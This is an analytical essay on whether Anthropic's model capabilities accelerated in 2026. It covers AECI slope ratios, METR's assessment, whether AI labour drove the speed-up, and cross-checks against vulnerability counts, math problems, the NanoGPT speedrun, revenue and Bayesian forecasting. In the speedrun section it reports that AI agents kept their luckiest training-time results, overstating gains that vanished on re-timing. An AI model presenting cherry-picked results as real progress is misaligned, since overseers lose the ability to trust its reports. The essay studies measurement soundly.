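Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the safety report released with the model, introduced the AECI. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It took each Claude model's best score across effort settings and kept only the models that set a new record. Like Ho and colleagues, it then fitted two lines and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it. It did this with the break at the date of each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

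The ratio of late to early slope is highest when the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.6, with reported slopes of 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 after. The late line is fitted to only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it passes exactly through both and leaves no scatter for estimating its error. The models came out two months apart, so the late slope amounts to a gain of about 11 points. If each score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 2.2 to 6.4. The slope is just as sensitive to dates, and the ratio would have been 2.9 if Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later.

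A single high score at the end of the data also produces a wide spread between the three ratios, with the highest at the last break date. Suppose capability grows by a steady 16 points a year and models appear in months 0, 4, 6.5 and 8.5, but the last one scores 8 points too high. A break at the first model gives a ratio of 1.6, a break at the second gives 2.3, and a break at the third gives 4.0. A lasting change of slope at the first model would instead make the ratio fall at later break dates, because those dates would put some of the fast progress into the early line. In April, the high score could have been an outlier, a level shift or the start of a new slope.

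### How Anthropic checked the bend

Anthropic drew the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This probably understates the uncertainty, because any two subsamples share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average over independent benchmarks, the spread between such subsamples is half the true sampling error.

Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reported that the ratio was relatively stable. In its conclusion, Anthropic wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. Both statements can be true if the ratio moved a lot but stayed above 1.

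In the most useful check, a walk-forward test, Anthropic refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it arrives. The check matters because two-line fits often raise false alarms. But Anthropic published no ratios from it, so outsiders cannot tell how unusual Mythos Preview was.

Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks and acknowledged that this is also a selection. Most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few help estimate the score on which the question depends. METR's time horizon gave only a lower bound for this model, so it did not help.

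### Anthropic's case that AI was not the cause

Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upward, said it did not know whether the bend would last, and gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace.

The most direct argument was that people had made the advances behind the model. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. It gave outside reviewers more detail but kept the advances themselves secret. Researchers may underrate AI's help with routine coding, and the claim covers only the gains that Anthropic could identify. If the claim is right, a few specific human advances would cause only a level shift in the trend, unless similar advances kept coming.

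Anthropic also argued that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the models that helped build it, not Mythos Preview itself. That is correct, but earlier Claude models could still have contributed to the slope, so the question about AI labour remains open. Staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so any help it gave would show up in the models released later in the year.

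Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that this raised the overall pace of research less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It calculated that doubling the pace would take a productivity uplift roughly ten times larger.

That result depends on how strongly progress responds to labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

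software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

R&D compute is the computing power that a company spends on experiments. If it stays fixed, a fourfold gain in labour speeds up software progress by 4^0.55, or 2.1 times. But models also improve because training runs get bigger, which faster researchers do not change. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that software progress would have to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which implies that software supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. Anthropic's requirement of about a fortyfold uplift then implies a labour exponent of only 0.25 to 0.3. The table shows the overall pace, as a multiple of the old one, under both exponents. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff were informally estimating the twelvefold uplift by November.

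| Gain in researchers' output | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent implied by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 | about 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.5 to 2.9 | about 1.6 |
| 40 times | 4.3 to 5.4 | 2 |

In April, then, Anthropic's denial held under either exponent. By November it held only under the lower one.

The fourfold figure is doubtful. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, takes it to mean that AI was as valuable as having employees work four times as many hours, and considers that very unlikely. A smaller uplift would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion, but staff surveys of this kind are weak evidence in either direction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which relied on a staff survey about Opus 4.6. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one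 missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgement on other evidence.

Lastly, Anthropic reported that staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major discoveries in its first weeks, but that each contribution proved smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This is the weakest of the four arguments, because Anthropic followed up only on positive claims, which it acknowledged created some selection bias, and because a model can speed up research through reliable execution even if it discovers nothing itself.

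### From April to October

The next result suggested a return to the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. At 16 points a year, that put Opus 4.7 about three weeks ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview more than four months ahead. But Mythos Preview belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, so the Opus 4.7 score was not evidence of whether the gain would last for models of that size. Opus 4.7 also set no record, so a chart showing only records would have left it out. A forecaster that spring had good reason to favour an outlier or a level shift as the explanation for the jump.

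According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's new risk report in August described AI as making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident than before because its task-based tests were reaching their ceilings. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

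The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a rule with a cutoff at 2 gives an almost arbitrary answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

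On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to accelerate internal research as "in line with current trends". That is reassuring only if the trend had not already steepened, since a model could match a steeper trend and still be part of a break.

Later cards moved towards estimates of a faster pace, according to Mowshowitz. The Claude Opus 5.5 card, in late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put the AECI slope ratio at about 1.7. These figures don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.7, because the Opus figure is a lower limit and refitting the index can change its past scores.

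### METR's assessment

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff then investigated from inside the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

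The findings appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks and takes March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The main public evidence is the AECI:

| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
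| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR added recent models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could support the claim that the only change was a step at Mythos Preview, but argues that it no longer holds once the internal models are added.

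The interval describes the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis, while the range shows how much the estimate changes when METR makes other defensible choices. At 1.1, there is almost nothing to explain.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its old slope too flat or its later gain too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The history of the public index suggests a third. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and its models led the frontier for a while, so an industry-wide baseline starting in March 2024 already includes much of that faster pace. Anthropic's acceleration would then partly reflect catching up.

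METR had more access than any outsider before it, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, but readers cannot check that evidence themselves. Even METR does not regard it as conclusive, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

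### Outlier, level shift or slope change

The jump at Claude Mythos Preview was not an outlier, because later models did not return to the old trend line. METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025, compared with roughly 15 before.

The 4.3 ratio did not hold up either, because it implied a slope of 67.4 points a year, more than twice what Anthropic went on to achieve. The lowest of Anthropic's three ratios, 1.86, nearly matched METR's 1.9. A forecaster in April who relied on the fit with the most models after the break would have predicted about the right pace, while one who took the middle of the range would have expected progress to triple in speed.

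A pure level shift also fits badly once the internal models are included, but a level shift combined with a slope change fits well. dprkay replotted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this fit the data closely. Over the next year, slopes of 1.9 and 1.63 times the old one would differ by about four points, or three months of progress at the old pace. The series is too short to choose between them.

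The break also seems to have come before Mythos Preview, the model that drew attention to it, since METR dates the start of the faster period to October 2025, six months earlier. Anthropic reported a bend in April 2026, and METR confirmed the change in November, thirteen months after its own start date. Without the unreleased models, confirmation would have taken longer.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. But the snapshot METR tested was already in the 5 November assessment, under the name "Model 3 Early", so counting the release as a new confirmation would use the same evidence twice.

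### Was AI labour the cause?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also thought that other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, which supports Anthropic's account that human advances were behind Mythos Preview. Both judgements can be true if human ideas started the acceleration and AI has since sustained it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that sustaining it is hard because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She estimates that researchers would now have to be about ten times as productive, close to the staff's own figure of twelve.

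The code that Anthropic's staff produce provides some evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, used the figure in several economic models, all of which gave a research uplift above 2. With the exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2 would raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30%, so code output alone does not establish a doubling.

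One of two rival explanations worth taking seriously is that Anthropic got its gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued this after METR's assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On the public ECI, OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 change, because they were not yet good enough. If reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's doubling, it could also explain Anthropic's without any new cause.

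Tadepalli's explanation is more computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more of it, because otherwise their ideas wait to be tested. Suppose labour and R&D compute both grow until software progress runs three times as fast. By the formula, labour alone would have made it only 3^0.55, or 1.8, times as fast, about 40% of the gain. Tadepalli accordingly puts AI's share below half. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but training compute is not the same as the compute used for experiments. One could also credit AI with the extra experiments if the company bought the computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster.

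AI's share of the increase matters for Anthropic's threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. With a share of 40%, the factor is under 1.4. Neither is enough under the April wording, which required AI itself to have doubled the pace. As Cotra reads the version in force since July, overall progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation must be a plausible cause, so she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a stock market filing that same week, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

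Future scores could help distinguish these explanations. A one-time change in training methods should make the line steeper but still straight, as OpenAI's was after 2024. AI that improves its own development should keep steepening the line, unless ideas get harder to find just as quickly. The AECI record since October 2025 is too short to show which is happening, and the evidence that persuaded METR remains redacted.

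## Checking a suspected break against other indicators

METR's judgement that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast depends mainly on one company's index and on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders can still look for a change of pace in other indicators, such as the number of software flaws researchers find, the mathematical problems they solve and the money customers spend on AI. Each is a poor measure of capability by itself. Central banks have the same problem with economic growth, so they combine hundreds of weak indicators in a single model.

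### How a nowcast works

Statistical offices publish a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), the economy's total output, only after the quarter ends. Surveys, job counts and production figures come out sooner, and a *nowcast* uses them to estimate growth in the current quarter. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, built one for the United States from about 200 monthly series, which arrive in 35 releases a month. Their *dynamic factor model* splits each series into a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own:

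xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + ξᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the value of series i in month t and μᵢ is its average. The common component, f, is roughly the state of the economy, and λᵢ sets how strongly the series responds to it. ξᵢₜ is the series' own noise. The model is dynamic because f depends on its value in the previous month. Giannone and colleagues used two such components to estimate GDP growth.

A Kalman filter updates f with each release. It gives a series that has not come out yet infinite noise variance, so that series gets no weight. In its weekly nowcast, the New York Fed calls the gap between a release and the model's prediction "news" and multiplies it by a weight for that series. In one week of July 2023, bad news from manufacturing surveys and foreign trade lowered its growth estimate by 0.6 percentage points.

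Suppose a forecaster expects 2% growth, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Three releases follow, and the table shows the growth rate each implies.

| Release | Standard deviation of its noise | Implied growth | Surprise | Gain | New nowcast | Standard deviation of the nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business survey | 1.0 | 4.0% | +2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.71 |
| Payroll jobs | 0.7 | 2.0% | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.50 |
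| Industrial production | 1.0 | 3.5% | +1.0 | 0.2 | 2.7% | 0.45 |

The survey and industrial production are equally noisy, but the survey moves the nowcast much more because it arrives first. In the real data, Giannone and colleagues also found that the release containing the Philadelphia Fed's early business survey reduced uncertainty the most, while industrial production came too late to add much. Early in a quarter, with almost no data about that quarter, the model did worse than assuming constant growth. Beyond the current quarter, neither the model nor professional forecasters did better than that assumption.

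### When agreement counts

The model assumes that each series' noise is unrelated to the noise in the others. If so, several series that all rise unexpectedly probably reflect a change in f. If their noise has a common source, the model mistakes that source for the economy. When n equally noisy series have errors with variance s² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

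If the series have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, ten of them provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can provide more evidence than two independent ones.

Boivin and Ng (2003) showed in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?* that including every series twice does not improve the estimate, and that adding series with strongly correlated errors can make it worse. In their economic data, the errors of 115 of the 147 series had correlations above 0.5. Forecasts from as few as 40 selected series were often as good as or better than forecasts from all 147.

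The New York Fed deals with shared noise by adding components for groups of similar series, such as surveys and labour market data. Pessimism that shows up only in surveys then has less effect on the growth estimate.

### The two bends of 2024

The ECI is itself a simple factor model, with one capability estimate per AI model instead of one value of f per month. Each benchmark's slope corresponds to λ.

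The 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons may not independently confirm the 90% acceleration in Epoch AI's ECI. METR runs its own tasks, and Epoch AI described the two accelerations as consistent. But developers were training models on the kinds of tasks that both series use, and both series may have moved to tests that separate models more sharply at about the time of the accelerations. Either change could steepen both trends without a general speed-up in AI progress.

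The two bends also differ in size. If five ECI points always correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, both slopes should have risen by the same proportion, but the ECI's rose by 90% and the horizon's by 40%. If the ECI, METR's horizons and Epoch AI's mathematics index share half of their error variance, together they provide only as much evidence as 1.5 independent series.

A statistical model with a component shared by computer-marked tests could in principle show whether general ability also sped up. It would need several long data series from outside that group. WeirdML comes closest and shows no bend, but its record is short.

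One measurement can easily be mistaken for several independent ones, as a case from spring 2026 shows. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared Claude Mythos Preview's position on two indices. The model's estimated public ECI score, about 161, was on trend, while the AECI showed six months of progress in two months. But a reader pointed out that the public estimate was converted from Anthropic's own data. Todd's prediction that METR would find a time horizon of about 40 hours also came from a correlation with the AECI, so if the AECI score was wrong, all three figures were wrong.

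### Discoveries since January 2026

Public discoveries are a useful check because no test designer chose their difficulty. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected all the data they could find on the pace of discovery in software security, mathematics and optimization. They looked for changes in slope, using January 2026 as the candidate date. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

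Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The table's annual pace for 2026 extends the rate counted so far to the full year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual pace in 2026, as a multiple of 2025 | Marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 | 37 |
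| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 | 26 |

Chance cannot explain increases of this size, but the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as how good their tools are. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing flaws. The labels that mark flaws as found with AI are also unreliable. For 14 of cURL's 15 marked flaws, the evidence of AI use is that the finder worked for an AI security company. At Microsoft, uncredited AI use may account for much of the rise, or AI may have had little to do with it.

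The extra flaws are not all trivial, since the share that cURL's maintainers rated low in severity fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. The AI-marked flaws were rated low more often than the others, though. Attackers' use of flaws has grown much less than disclosure. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited flaws. Exploitation often follows disclosure by months or years, so growth in exploited flaws may still catch up.

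Even if better models caused the whole rise in vulnerability counts, their rate of improvement need not have changed. Steadily improving models find almost nothing until they can spot flaws that experts missed, and then they find many at once. The counts are therefore good evidence that models passed a useful level by early 2026, but weak evidence that they were improving faster.

Cunningham and Rush thought that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated and that the acceleration was hard to measure. New preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. But AI makes papers quicker to write, so more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries.

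Lists of open problems are a stricter measure. Mathematicians solved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. Two more and half of a third were solved in 2026 by mid-August, and AI solved the half and one of the other two. If the half counts as a full solution, the chance of three or more solutions in that period at the old pace is about 11%, so this is weak evidence of a speed-up. Problems on the study's other famous lists, such as David Hilbert's problems of 1900 and the Millennium Prize Problems, are solved too rarely to date a break.

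The longer list of problems that Paul Erdős posed shows more solutions in 2026, many of them by AI, but also an increase in 2024 that Cunningham and Rush cannot explain. They took the dates from papers cited on a website whose owner, Thomas Bloom, warns against using it to measure how quickly people solve the problems.

Seven optimization series showed no clear acceleration. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four annual releases between 2022 and 2025. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time for training a standard image classifier by about 23%, but human contestants had made gains of that size before.

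Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an AI model to beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried, at very little cost. They suggest that people may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, that the tasks may differ in how well they suit AI, or that some of the data may be poor.

Their other suggestion, secrecy, matters most for AI research. OpenAI reported that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made OpenAI's models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. This gain does not appear in any of the seven series. Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders develop frontier models. Research inside the companies could therefore speed up while the public records continued at their old pace.

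### The NanoGPT speedrun

One of the seven series, the NanoGPT speedrun, is close to AI research. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight graphics processors as fast as they can. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, a period in which the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. None of the four contains a deep new idea, but most recent human records don't either, and four cases are too few to conclude that agents' ideas are shallower. The public data also omit failed attempts, the cost of the agents' runs and how much people guided them.

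The speedrun's history gives no clean baseline for a break test. Contestants mostly applied published research at first, so only one of the first 20 records came from an original idea, compared with a third of later records. Progress almost stopped between January and August 2025 but has been regular since September. Cunningham and Rush think uncredited AI use could have caused the recovery, which began around when METR thinks Anthropic's speed-up started. However, progress in a contest this small can recover for many reasons.

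Running agents on the task under controlled conditions avoids the problem of assigning credit. In July, METR (2026) started six agent runs from the same record and compared their gains with the cost of human work, roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which a human would achieve the same gain. After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons were between zero and $3,000.

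GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to reduce training time, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. Training times vary from run to run, and the agents had kept the luckiest results, just as a frontier series keeps lucky scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR considers them small compared with the human effort already spent.

The AI company Prime Intellect later tested many models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Claude Fable 5 cut the count from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record of 2,600. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Part of Fable 5's lead came from running for 8.7 days, about three times as long as the others. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% and Opus 5 had closed 36%. Human solutions to the speedrun are public, so models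 may also have learned some of them in training.

These experiments can give an earlier warning than benchmark trends. METR calls an acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because it appears only once a company has built better models. Researchers can measure an agent's skill at improving training methods before the models it helps build come out.

### Company revenue

Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because a company cannot easily inflate what customers pay. The frontier AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

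Much of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the companies' combined revenue. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half, even though neither company has sped up. Total growth would reach eightfold this way only if Anthropic had about 70% of the revenue, and it had less than half. The rest of the acceleration came from faster growth at Anthropic, which reached an annual rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026.

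Todd wanted to see whether Anthropic could keep growing faster than OpenAI once it had most of the revenue. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters as $4.8 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Revenue grew at an annual rate of 34-fold in the second quarter and 4.4-fold in the third, the latter not far above OpenAI's usual pace. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a securities filing put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion, confirming the slowdown.

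Revenue growth therefore fell sharply in the same months that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both can be true because Anthropic can sell only as much AI as it has the computing power to run. Todd had already predicted that a shortage of computing power would end the 81-fold pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, close to the third quarter's pace of revenue growth.

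Todd also watches the price of renting AI chips, which rose about 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year. Better models could raise that price by making each chip more valuable, but a shortage of chips would raise it too.

### Which indicators could contradict a benchmark break

An indicator that shows no bend is evidence against a break only if a real break would probably have bent it. The table shows whether this is true of each indicator.

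| Indicator | Delay | What could move it without a change in capability | Could it contradict a benchmark break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI and METR horizons, as checks on each other | Weeks, while evaluators run the tests | New tests that separate models more sharply | Only weakly, because they share errors |
| Software vulnerabilities | Weeks or months until disclosure | More money spent on searching | Yes, for a break in hacking skill, if the count stayed flat despite heavy spending |
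| Solved mathematical problems | Months, for checking and publication | More effort on famous lists | Hardly, because solutions are too rare |
| Public optimization records | Short, but secret gains never appear | More or fewer contestants | Only for research outside the companies |
| Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun | None, and they may lead the benchmarks | Longer runs, or solutions in the training data | Yes, for the claim that AI labour caused the break |
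| Revenue and chip prices | Months, while customers adopt new models | Prices, market share and the supply of chips | Not over a few quarters |

The best check on the ECI and METR's horizons would be a long series on work that a computer cannot mark, but the table contains none. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two highest scorers on the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees. One round of tests shows the models' level but not how fast they are improving. If Epoch AI repeated the tests on older models and on each new one, the results would form a trend free of automatic marking errors, and a steady trend would be real evidence against a general speed-up.

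## When a new result should change a forecast

Other indicators can seldom confirm or rule out a break within a few months, so a forecaster usually has to decide how to interpret a surprising score before much evidence is available. The decision depends on how much better the score fits a break than the old trend, and on how plausible a break was beforehand.

### The odds after one surprising score

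Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of a break afterwards = odds of a break beforehand × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the score if there was a break, divided by its probability if there was none.

In the filter example, the trend predicts 8 hours and the new model scores 16, one doubling higher. The standard deviation is 0.6 doublings for the prediction and 0.9 for the measurement, which combine to √(0.6² + 0.9²) = 1.08. Suppose the forecaster had given a 10% chance to a level shift of one doubling. A score of 16 hours is what the forecaster would expect after such a shift, and it is about two thirds as probable without one, because it is then 0.92 standard deviations too high. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, which raises the probability of a level shift from 10% to only about 15%.

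For a surprise of d doublings, a supposed shift of J doublings and a combined standard deviation of s, the formula is

likelihood ratio = exp(J(2d − J) / (2s²))

When the surprise is half the size of the shift, the likelihood ratio is 1. A score half a doubling above the trend is therefore no evidence for or against a one-doubling shift, even if it looks like the start of one on a chart.

The table shows what a tighter measurement or a higher starting probability would do to the same 16-hour score.

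| Standard deviation of the measurement, in doublings | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shift, starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 15% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 18% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 25% | 57% |
| 0 | 4.0 | 31% | 63% |

A forecaster who starts with a 30% probability of a shift and has a poor measurement ends up more convinced than one who starts at 10% and has a perfect measurement. Two careful people can therefore disagree about the same chart without either making a mistake. A precise measurement still helps, partly because it can count against a shift. If the new model had scored exactly on trend, a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have cut the 10% to under 4%, and the noisy one only to about 7%.

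Five independent results, each one doubling above the trend line, would multiply the odds by about 8.5 and bring the probability to 48%. But the forecaster compares all five with the same old line, so if that line is too low, all five will look too high. Because they share the line's uncertainty of 0.6 doublings, the five results carry only as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and the probability reaches 23%. Even a hundred such results could not raise it above 31% without a better estimate of the old line. These figures would be lower still if the results also shared errors from the same few long tasks.

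The formula doesn't suit very large surprises because it assumes normally distributed errors, and tests sometimes go badly wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest and lowest estimates, for example, were more than four doublings apart. Suppose one result in twenty carries an extra error with a standard deviation of three doublings. The likelihood ratio for a one-doubling shift is then 3.4 when the score is two doublings above trend, 6.0 at three, 3.6 at four and 1.8 at five. Beyond about three doublings, a higher score is increasingly likely to be a faulty measurement, so the forecaster should find out how the test went before changing the forecast.

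### What each explanation does to a two-year forecast

A slope change is harder than a level shift to detect from one result. Suppose the doubling time fell from seven months to four when the previous model came out, three months ago. The faster trend would now be only a third of a doubling above the old one, so a score one doubling above the old trend is just 1.3 times as likely under the faster trend as under the old one. The table gives the old trend a prior probability of 80% and each kind of break 10%.

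| Explanation | Probability before | Probability after | True horizon now | Horizon in two years | Months until 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, with the score an outlier or ordinary error | 80% | 74% | 8 h | 86 h | 49 |
| Level shift of one doubling | 10% | 14% | 16 h | 172 h | 42 |
| Slope change to four months | 10% | 12% | 10 h | 640 h | 27 |

A level shift brings every later milestone seven months closer. A slope change shortens the remaining wait by three sevenths, so it has the largest effect on the most distant milestones.

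Averaging the three forecasts in doublings, weighted by their probabilities, gives 113 hours before the score and 120 after it. The score is also evidence that the old line was too low. The filter corrects for this by applying its gain of 0.31 to the part of the surprise that each explanation doesn't account for, which raises the average to about 143 hours. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the revision comes from redrawing the old line and a quarter from a stronger belief in a break. A forecaster who instead switched entirely to the slope change would forecast 640 hours, even though that explanation has only a 12% probability.

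### The American productivity boom of the 1990s

The Federal Reserve faced this problem in the mid-1990s. Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 and by about 3% after that, according to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*. Quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points, so a change of one and a half points could not be detected from any single quarter.

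Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, suspected that computers had raised the trend in productivity growth. In December 1995 he told the Fed's interest-rate committee that the figures did not show it mainly because "the data are lousy", and that nobody could be sure for perhaps five to ten years. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the argument through the committee's transcripts. Meyer recalls in *Inside the FOMC* that when he joined the Fed as a governor in June 1996, many of its staff already feared that workers would soon demand higher wages. By the second half of that year unemployment was falling, and a sizeable minority of the committee wanted to raise rates before inflation picked up. Greenspan replied that faster productivity growth would hold prices down, and the committee kept its rate at 5.25%.

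Early figures showed annual US productivity growth falling from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later, but revised figures showed it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). Revisions also raised growth estimates for the years before the productivity boom. Average growth from 1989 to 1995 was 0.89% in the September 1996 data, 1.40% in the February 2000 data and 1.51% in the June 2026 data, according to The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026). One reason was a 1999 decision to count software as investment.

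The figures showed a slowdown, so no break test could have found an acceleration in them, and forecasters did not find one either. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, working paper 2004, journal version 2007) compared a Kalman filter with the long-run forecasts that two government bodies and a survey of professional forecasters published each winter. The filter moved its trend estimate by 11.5% of each year's surprise.

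| Estimated long-run growth, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
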